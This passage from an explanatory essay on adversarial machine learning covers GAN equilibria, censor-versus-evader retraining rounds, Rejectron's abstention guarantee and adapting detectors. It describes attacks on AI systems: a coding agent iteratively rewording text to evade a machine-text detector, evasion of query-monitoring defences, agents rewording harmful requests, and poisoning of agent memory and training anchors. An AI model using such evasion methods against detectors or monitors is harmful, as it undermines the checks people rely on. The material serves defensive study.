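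Farnia and Ozdaglar also checked whether real GANs reach an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At an equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's loss. In all six cases the loss fell rapidly and the images completely lost their quality, much as the attacker in the frozen example drifted away from genuine mail. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports the same behaviour in other trained GANs that had been producing realistic images. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (2022) adds that a finite number of samples can also leave a GAN without an equilibrium.

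So a generator can produce convincing fakes while the contest is still unsettled, and its fakes may stay convincing only because the discriminator keeps responding. Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest a different idea of equilibrium that reflects this. They replace the payoff V(G, D) with

max_D̃ [ V(G, D̃) − ‖D̃ − D‖² ],

where D̃ is a revised discriminator. The generator is now judged after the discriminator has had a chance to adjust, at a cost that grows with the size of the adjustment. For Wasserstein GANs, they prove that the generator closest to the genuine data gives an equilibrium of this new game. A retrained filter is in a similar position, since it always gets another move but can't change without limit.

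### Four rounds of disguised traffic

Theory does not settle how quickly a real attacker becomes less able to evade the classifier. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) reports an experiment in which a censor and an evader compete over encrypted internet traffic. The censor sees only the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets of a connection, and tries to identify the application. The evader tries to make a blocked application look like a particular permitted one. It can only pad or delay packets because the connection still has to work, which is the payload constraint in this setting.

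In each round, the evader trained a generator from scratch against a substitute classifier. The censor then trained a classifier from scratch on the original data and an equally large, correctly labelled sample of that round's disguised connections. It did not keep attacks from earlier rounds. The table shows how often connections passed as the chosen application, for NetGuise and two earlier attacks, averaged over four pairs of applications in one dataset.

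| Attack | Before retraining | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |

Against NetGuise, the classifier gained 19.6 percentage points in the first round, then 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. Each gain was a bit more than half the one before. If that continued, later rounds would add about four points in total, and the evader would level off near 39%. Four rounds are too few to be confident of this.

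A plateau would not by itself show that the two sides had reached an equilibrium. All three attacks faced a censor that retrained in the same way, yet they were approaching very different levels. The plateau therefore depends on the attacker's method, and another method might outperform NetGuise.

The censor kept only the latest attacks. That led to an endless cycle in the three-message example, but here the censor made steady progress. Each new generator started from scratch, so it could return to an old disguise if the classifier no longer detected it. The steady progress suggests that the classifier could still detect most old disguises, probably because disguises made only by padding and delaying have a lot in common. By contrast, Dunn and colleagues' image generator had no limit on how far its images could depart from existing ones, and it still fooled its classifier more than 80% of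 the time after 30 rounds.

The evader in this experiment saw all 30 packets before altering the first one, which is impossible on a live connection, so Wu and colleagues present the full view as an upper limit. When the evader had to decide packet by packet against a classifier that did not retrain, its average success on the same dataset was 33.2% instead of 82.0%, and on a dataset of mobile traffic it was 5.6%. The censor may also have had an advantage. As Wu and colleagues describe the procedure, it retrained on disguised versions of the test connections themselves, so some of its gains may come from recognising those particular connections.

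They also let the censor observe more packets. Increasing the number from 30 to 50 cut the evader's success rate from 82.4% to 43.6%, almost exactly the rate reached after four rounds of retraining, and the classifier was no worse on ordinary traffic. With 100 packets, the success rate fell to 26.1%. The comparison favours this defence because the evader still disguised only the first 30 packets and had no chance to respond to the change. But the result suggests that a defender should consider what else the classifier could observe before retraining it again.

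### What each round costs

With every round, the examples labelled "attack" in the defender's training data look more like genuine traffic. Wu and colleagues warn that a censor who tightens the boundary around disguised connections risks blocking permitted ones. They report only evasion rates for the four rounds, so their results don't show how much of the improvement involved blocking permitted connections.

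A few false positives would cancel the later gains. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 connections are disguised. In the first round of retraining, the share of these that the censor failed to recognise as the blocked application fell from 90.2% to 72.5%, so it identified 177 more. In the fourth round, the share fell from 58.2% to 55.5%, so it identified only 27 more. If that fourth round also raised the false positive rate on the other 99,000 connections by just 0.03 percentage points, the censor would wrongly block about 30 more connections, which exceeds the 27 it gained.

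*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) pits a classifier that detects hidden AI training against attempts to evade it over five rounds. It reports 98.2% accuracy with a false positive rate of 3.06% on undisguised workloads.

The defender also needs labels to retrain. In these experiments, the defender receives the latest attacks correctly labeled. In practice, the attacks that matter most are the ones the classifier missed. People can report spam they receive, but nobody reports a blocked application that has passed as video streaming, so a censor who can't find such connections can't retrain on them.

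In each new round, the attacker has to find a new disguise. NetGuise's generator trains on a single graphics card and then disguises a connection in about a millisecond. The larger burden is the overhead on every connection. In the main tests, the disguise added about 26% to the data sent and 38% to the time taken. Retraining the classifier can increase this overhead even when it doesn't stop the attack, because the disguises with the least overhead tend to fail first.

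How quickly each side responds may matter more than whether an equilibrium exists. If the defender takes d days to notice a new attack and retrain, and the attacker then takes a days to find another that works, the attacker has a working attack for d/(a + d) of the time. With a = 1 and d = 7, that is 88%. Cutting d to 1 lowers it to 50%, even if retraining doesn't make the classifier any better at resisting attacks it hasn't seen.

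Frequent retraining can also interrupt an attack before it finishes. Lowd and Meek's median attack on a naive Bayes filter took 261,000 test messages. An attacker who could send 10,000 a day would need about 26 days, so a provider that retrained every week would change the filter several times during the attack. But with only the 1,000 most common words, the same attack took 25,000 messages, or two and a half days, and an attack that needs 1,000 queries would take less than three hours. With weekly retraining, the filter would usually stay the same throughout attacks that short.

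## Whether a classifier that adapts during use does better

A retrained classifier stays fixed until its next version, and an attacker who needs only 1,000 queries can finish before that version arrives. An adapting classifier can remove this delay by changing before it answers. In the three-message example, suppose a provider holds back each batch of 2,000 messages for a few minutes and knows from experience that 1,000 of them are genuine (500 As, 300 Bs and 200 Cs). An attacker who has studied yesterday's scores sends 1,000 As. The provider sees 1,500 As where it expected 500, so it scores A at 500/1,500, or 1/3, before delivering anything and without anyone having to label a message.

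Against frozen scores, the attacker could reach an average score of 0.714 by sending only As. Against this adapting provider, the best possible average is 1/2, and the attacker reaches it only by matching the genuine mix. Adaptation therefore restores the order of moves in the GAN theorem, where the discriminator responds last, so the attacker again does best by imitating genuine data. This helps the defender most when the payload makes imitation impossible.

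### A guarantee against any input

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) analyses how much a learner gains by acting after an attacker who can send any input. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the learner's code, then takes n fresh genuine inputs and replaces as many as they like with any others. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and chooses which inputs to classify and which to abstain on, and only wrong labels count as errors.

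The learner needs to be able to abstain because it would otherwise have to guess the label of inputs unlike anything in its training data. It also needs to see the batch first, or an attacker who found one input it misclassifies could fill the batch with copies of that input.

The algorithm, called Rejectron, works with a fixed class of possible rules, such as all classifiers that add up weights:

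1. Find a rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
2. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
3. Repeat until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.

Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles advertising, and the correct rule is some unknown cut-off. In the training data, all legitimate messages are below 0.3 and all spam is above 0.8, and the filter uses a cut-off of 0.7. The attacker sends spam at 0.6, which a fixed filter would deliver every time. If this spam makes up 20% of the batch, Rejectron finds that a cut-off of 0.5 fits the training data equally well but reverses the decision on that 20%. It therefore abstains on messages between 0.5 and 0.7. Legitimate messages below 0.3 still get through.

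Errors are provably rare because the algorithm could have picked the correct rule, which is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. When the algorithm stops, the correct rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the batch, and those disagreements are the errors.

Abstentions on genuine inputs are rare for a different reason. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, because every rule it picks agrees with h there. New genuine inputs come from the same source as the n training examples, so Rejectron is unlikely to abstain on many of them. This argument holds only if the region of abstention is not too complicated. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, which keeps the region simple enough.

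Balancing the two kinds of failure gives the bound

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker sends, the learner misclassifies at most a fraction ε* of the batch and would abstain on at most a fraction ε* of the original genuine inputs. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class of rules can label in every possible way. For classifiers that add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, d is the number of features plus one.

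### The price in abstentions

With nine features (d = 10) and 100,000 examples each for training and testing, ε* is about 5.9%. With a million of each, it is 2.0%. For a filter that uses 1,000 words, ε* is 59% with 100,000 messages, which is too high to be useful, and 7% with ten million. Large neural networks usually have a VC dimension far above the number of examples available, so the bound guarantees nothing for them.

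A defender can trade errors for abstentions, because the bound on abstentions is roughly

(2d/(nε)) · log₂(2n).

In the nine-feature case, allowing errors on 10% of the batch lowers the limit on abstentions for genuine inputs to 3.5%, while allowing only 1% raises it to 35%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. To reduce errors and abstentions to ε, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε², both for training and in the batch, compared with about d/ε for ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with the inputs.

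None of this limits how often the learner abstains on inputs the attacker has changed. If an attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the learner may abstain on all the replaced inputs and on unaltered inputs that make up as much as 5.9% of the batch, nearly 36% in total. A mail provider might send the messages its classifier abstains on to a quarantine folder or a human reviewer, so an attacker who can't get spam delivered can still fill the folder or take up the reviewer's time.

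The guarantee also applies to shares of a batch, so it is more useful to a provider than to the target of a single attack. If an attacker contributes 1,000 messages to a batch of 100,000, all of them could get through without violating a bound of 5.9%, because they make up only 1% of the batch.

Finally, the theorem assumes that every input has one correct label, that some rule in the class gets them all right, and that this rule doesn't change. Under this assumption, an exact copy of a genuine message is labeled genuine, so delivering it isn't an error, and the result doesn't conflict with the GAN theorem. In the three-message example, the same kind of message can come from either sender, so no rule gets every message right. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule is wrong up to a share η of the time, both in training and in use, no learner can guarantee that its error and abstention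 rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

The experiment used handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in every copy. These copies formed half of the test batch. The defence was a simplified version of the algorithm, which trained a second classifier to tell training images from batch images and abstained on those that clearly belonged to the batch. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but does not use the batch, had an error rate of 0.81% when the unfamiliar images were capital letters and 76.78% under attack. The experiment illustrates why the batch matters, but the attack was easy to spot because a check for near-duplicates would also have caught it.

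### Learning from unlabelled text

A company that runs a detector for machine-written text sees many texts but almost never learns whether a person or a machine wrote them. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes a detector that uses these unlabelled texts together with a collection of text known to be human. It searches for the rule that classifies the least unlabelled text as human while still classifying all the known human text as human.

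Human texts in the pool resemble the known ones, so the second requirement protects them. Suppose 40% of the pool is human and some rule separates human from machine text perfectly. Any rule that meets the requirement must classify at least that 40% as human. A rule that classifies only that 40% as human therefore identifies all the machine text, including text disguised after the detector's release. The argument assumes perfect separation, so the earlier bounds on text detection still apply.

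An adapting classifier also needs disguised texts to have something in common. Ren and colleagues expect this because many people use the same few language models and rewriting tools. A thousand texts in a new disguise form a visible cluster, even though one alone may be impossible to recognise.

The test used abstracts of scientific papers from 2020. The attacker was a coding agent, Claude Code, which wrote instructions for rewording machine-written abstracts, had a language model apply them to 15 examples, and revised the instructions based on how the detector classified the results. It repeated this until the detector usually classified the reworded abstracts as human-written. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, caught 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27.0% of the disguised ones. The adapting detector caught 93.3% of disguised text.

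The comparison favours the adapting detector in some ways. It had trained on abstracts from the same year, and three quarters of the sentences in its unlabelled pool were machine-written, many of them disguised in the same way as the sentences it was tested on. Pangram, a general-purpose product, had no access to this data. But Pangram had the advantage of classifying whole abstracts rather than single sentences.

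Comparing two versions of the same small network is more informative. One version learned from labelled examples of all earlier disguises and then faced a new one. The other had labels only for human text, plus an unlabelled pool that contained the new disguise. After three rounds, the version trained on labelled disguises caught 49.2% of machine-written sentences and the adapting version caught 99%. The attacker still found a disguise in the last round, but the search got harder as the labelled version learned more, going from 10 candidate instructions against Pangram at the start to 35.

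In each round, the attacker optimised its disguise against a frozen detector from the round before, and the new detector then refitted itself with that disguise in its pool. The attacker therefore never worked against the adaptation itself. Ren and colleagues think this makes their test conservative, because a detector that kept changing would be harder to optimise against. That may be true of an attacker who uses the same method, but one who knew about the pool might disguise each text differently, for example, which would leave no cluster to find. By the standard that Tramèr and colleagues applied to fixed defences, nobody has yet tested this defence properly. The 93.3% figure is best read as its performance against an attacker who doesn't know how it works.

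Adaptation also helps when nobody is attacking. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts that Ren and colleagues generated with the model. It did much better after an update in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of the model's text, and the reason for the difference is unclear. If the lower figure is right, the retrained product missed much of the model's text for about two months, which a detector with a current pool could have avoided.

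Adaptation adds little when a fixed detector already works well. On RAID, a public benchmark whose disguises do not change in response to the detector, the fixed version caught 98% or 99% of the machine-generated text under nearly every disguise, and the adapting version was usually a few percentage points worse. The exception was replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. The fixed detector caught 60% of that text on average, ranging from 10% to 100% across training runs, while the adapting one caught all of it.

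### Watching the queries

A classifier can also adapt to how people use it. An attacker who sees only labels has to search with many related queries. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, argue that a model that always answers truthfully can't stop this search, however well it is trained. For one standard attack, they prove that a defence can keep the attacker at a distance only if it sometimes gives an answer other than the true one and answers the same query differently depending on earlier queries.

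Earlier defences of this kind compared each query with previous ones and refused any that were too similar. Blacklight, the best known, does this without knowing which account a query came from. But an attacker can learn from refusals which queries look suspicious. An attack called OARS uses them to adjust its search until its queries are no longer refused.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore built a defence that misleads attackers instead of refusing their queries. A neural network maps each image to a point, keeping rotated or shifted copies close together. The defence stores the last query it flagged as part of an attack. If a new query falls within a certain radius of that one, the defence returns the second most likely label instead of the first. The defence can vary only this radius. A larger radius catches more of the attack but also gives wrong answers to more ordinary users,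 who can't tell that the answers are wrong.

Both sides use reinforcement learning, adjusting their strategies by trial and error to gain more reward. The defence gains reward for intercepting attack queries and loses it for intercepting ordinary ones. The attacker gains reward for bringing the altered image closer to the original. It controls the step sizes and the number of queries in its search, and if that isn't enough, it can rotate or shift images so that successive queries look unrelated. Stronger transformations hide the search better but make its measurements less accurate.

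They report that defences that monitor queries are a necessary addition to adversarial training. They also found that attackers that learn can evade these defences, but that the defences become more effective again when they learn too. Their attack evaded Blacklight without using its refusals as feedback, and their defence withstood the OARS attack.

The middle finding matters most for whether adaptation helps. To an attacker, a defence that reacts to queries by an unchanging rule is just a more complicated fixed classifier. The attacker can experiment with the rule and learn what gets past it, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did with a spam filter. If the defence can learn a new rule, the attacker can learn in response, so the contest continues. In these experiments each side learned while the other's strategy stayed the same, so each result shows a best response to one particular opponent.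 It remains an open problem, as it does for retraining, whether the two strategies would settle if both sides kept learning.

### Disguised traffic, with and without retraining

*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) separates the value of new training data from the value of a new random draw. In the study, a classifier tries to identify household devices from the size, timing and direction of their encrypted packets. The evader can pad, split or delay packets, or add dummy traffic. In the main setting, it may use at most 10% more bandwidth and 25 milliseconds of delay. For each ten-second window, it looks at the previous window and then chooses a disguise or leaves the traffic alone.

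The table gives the average macro-F1 of five types of classifier on three datasets. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed devices and false identifications, weights every device type equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Dataset | Ordinary traffic | Disguised, classifier not retrained | Disguised, classifier retrained | Retrained, new random draw of the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
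| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

Retraining on disguised traffic recovered everything the classifiers had lost on CIC-IoT-2022, about four fifths on UNSW and half on IoT Sentinel. The last column shows that fresh random choices gave the evader no further advantage once a classifier had learned what the disguises look like in general.

On CIC-IoT-2022 the evader applied the same 10% padding to three out of four windows, which probably made its disguises easy to learn. The smaller recovery on IoT Sentinel could mean that the disguise works better there, but that dataset also had only 178 windows of disguised traffic for retraining, compared with 4,500 in each of the others.

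The evader's own ability to adapt helped in some tests but not in others. On CIC-IoT-2022, classifiers that had not been trained on the disguises scored 0.796 against the adaptive evader, compared with 0.844 to 0.880 against simpler disguises, but this advantage disappeared after retraining. The adaptive evader kept a small advantage on IoT Sentinel. On UNSW, it did worse than all three simpler disguises against retrained classifiers.

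Worae and colleagues also tested neural networks that they updated in stages as more disguised traffic arrived. These networks still learned from labelled traffic between tests, so the study is closer to retraining than to the adaptation Ren and colleagues propose. It supports adaptation indirectly by showing how much a classifier can gain from examples of the current disguise, but it does not show that a classifier could gain as much without labels.

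For language models that act as agents, *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compares a defence that learns during use with several that don't. After each task, a second call to a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a general rule about what to check next time and retrieves the relevant rules when a similar request arrives. Against attackers who kept rewording their requests in response to the agent's answers, this defence let fewer attacks through than the fixed ones. It can learn from an attack only after the attack has succeeded and the judge has noticed it.

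### When the attacker supplies the data

An adapting classifier learns from its inputs, some of which the attacker writes. Suppose the attacker's payload fits only in C messages, and 1,000 of these arrive alongside the usual 1,000 genuine messages, which include 500 As and 200 Cs. The provider scores each type by the fraction of its messages that are genuine, so A and B score 1 and C scores 200/1,200, or 0.167. A threshold of 0.4 stops every attack but also blocks the 200 genuine Cs. The attacker then adds 3,000 harmless As as decoys. The score for A falls to 500/3,500, or 0.143, and the filter blocks the 500 genuine As as well. If the provider lowers the threshold enough to let the As through, the Cs also get through, including the attacks.

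Decoys work here because the provider treats every surplus message as an attack. The provider could defend itself by having someone read a sample of the As, which would show that the decoys are harmless. This would again require labels, though far fewer than retraining needs.

Another defense is to anchor the classifier to data the attacker can't change. Rejectron's limit on abstentions holds for every batch, including those with decoys, because the algorithm never abstains on anything in its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues add that extra training examples from the attacker do no harm if their labels are correct. The text detector's collection of known human writing is a similar anchor. But this kind of anchor also helps attacks if they overlap with genuine inputs. In the example, if some Cs were genuine, the provider would have to accept all Cs.

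The anchor, the collection of human writing, can also be contaminated. If machine-written text gets into it, the detector has to accept everything that resembles that text. Ren and colleagues point out that verified human text from after 2022 is expensive, since almost anything on the internet might now be machine-written. They name poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from, as a risk to their method but did not test it. Le and colleagues likewise cite attacks that plant false experience in an agent's memory, where it can affect later sessions.

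Adaptation did not cause the false flags in the last round of the text experiments, although critics also worry that a classifier trained to find something suspicious in every batch will accuse more innocent people. The adapting detector and the version that learned only from labels both wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. That rate is still far too high for a school that wants to accuse individual students. Pangram flagged practically no human abstracts in the test where it missed most of the disguised machine text.

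Over longer periods, a fixed detector can wrongly flag more human writing than one that adapts. Ren and colleagues trained a fixed detector on abstracts from 2010. Its false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from that year to 26.6% on those from 2020, because scientists' writing had changed. The rate for an adapting version rose from 9.8% to 10.2%, but that version used machine text as its anchor instead of human text and was worse at catching machine writing.

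An attacker who knows the update rule can plan for it, and the defences differ in how well they address this. Rejectron's guarantee already assumes such an attacker, who can work out in advance exactly where the algorithm will abstain, but it requires large batches, simple rules and abstentions. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use a defence that learns as the attacker does, and they don't claim that either side wins in the end. Their threat model also allows only one attack at a time, and a defence that draws its sphere around a single query might struggle with two searches in different places. For the text detector, the only support so far is the argument that a detector is harder to evade if it keeps changing.
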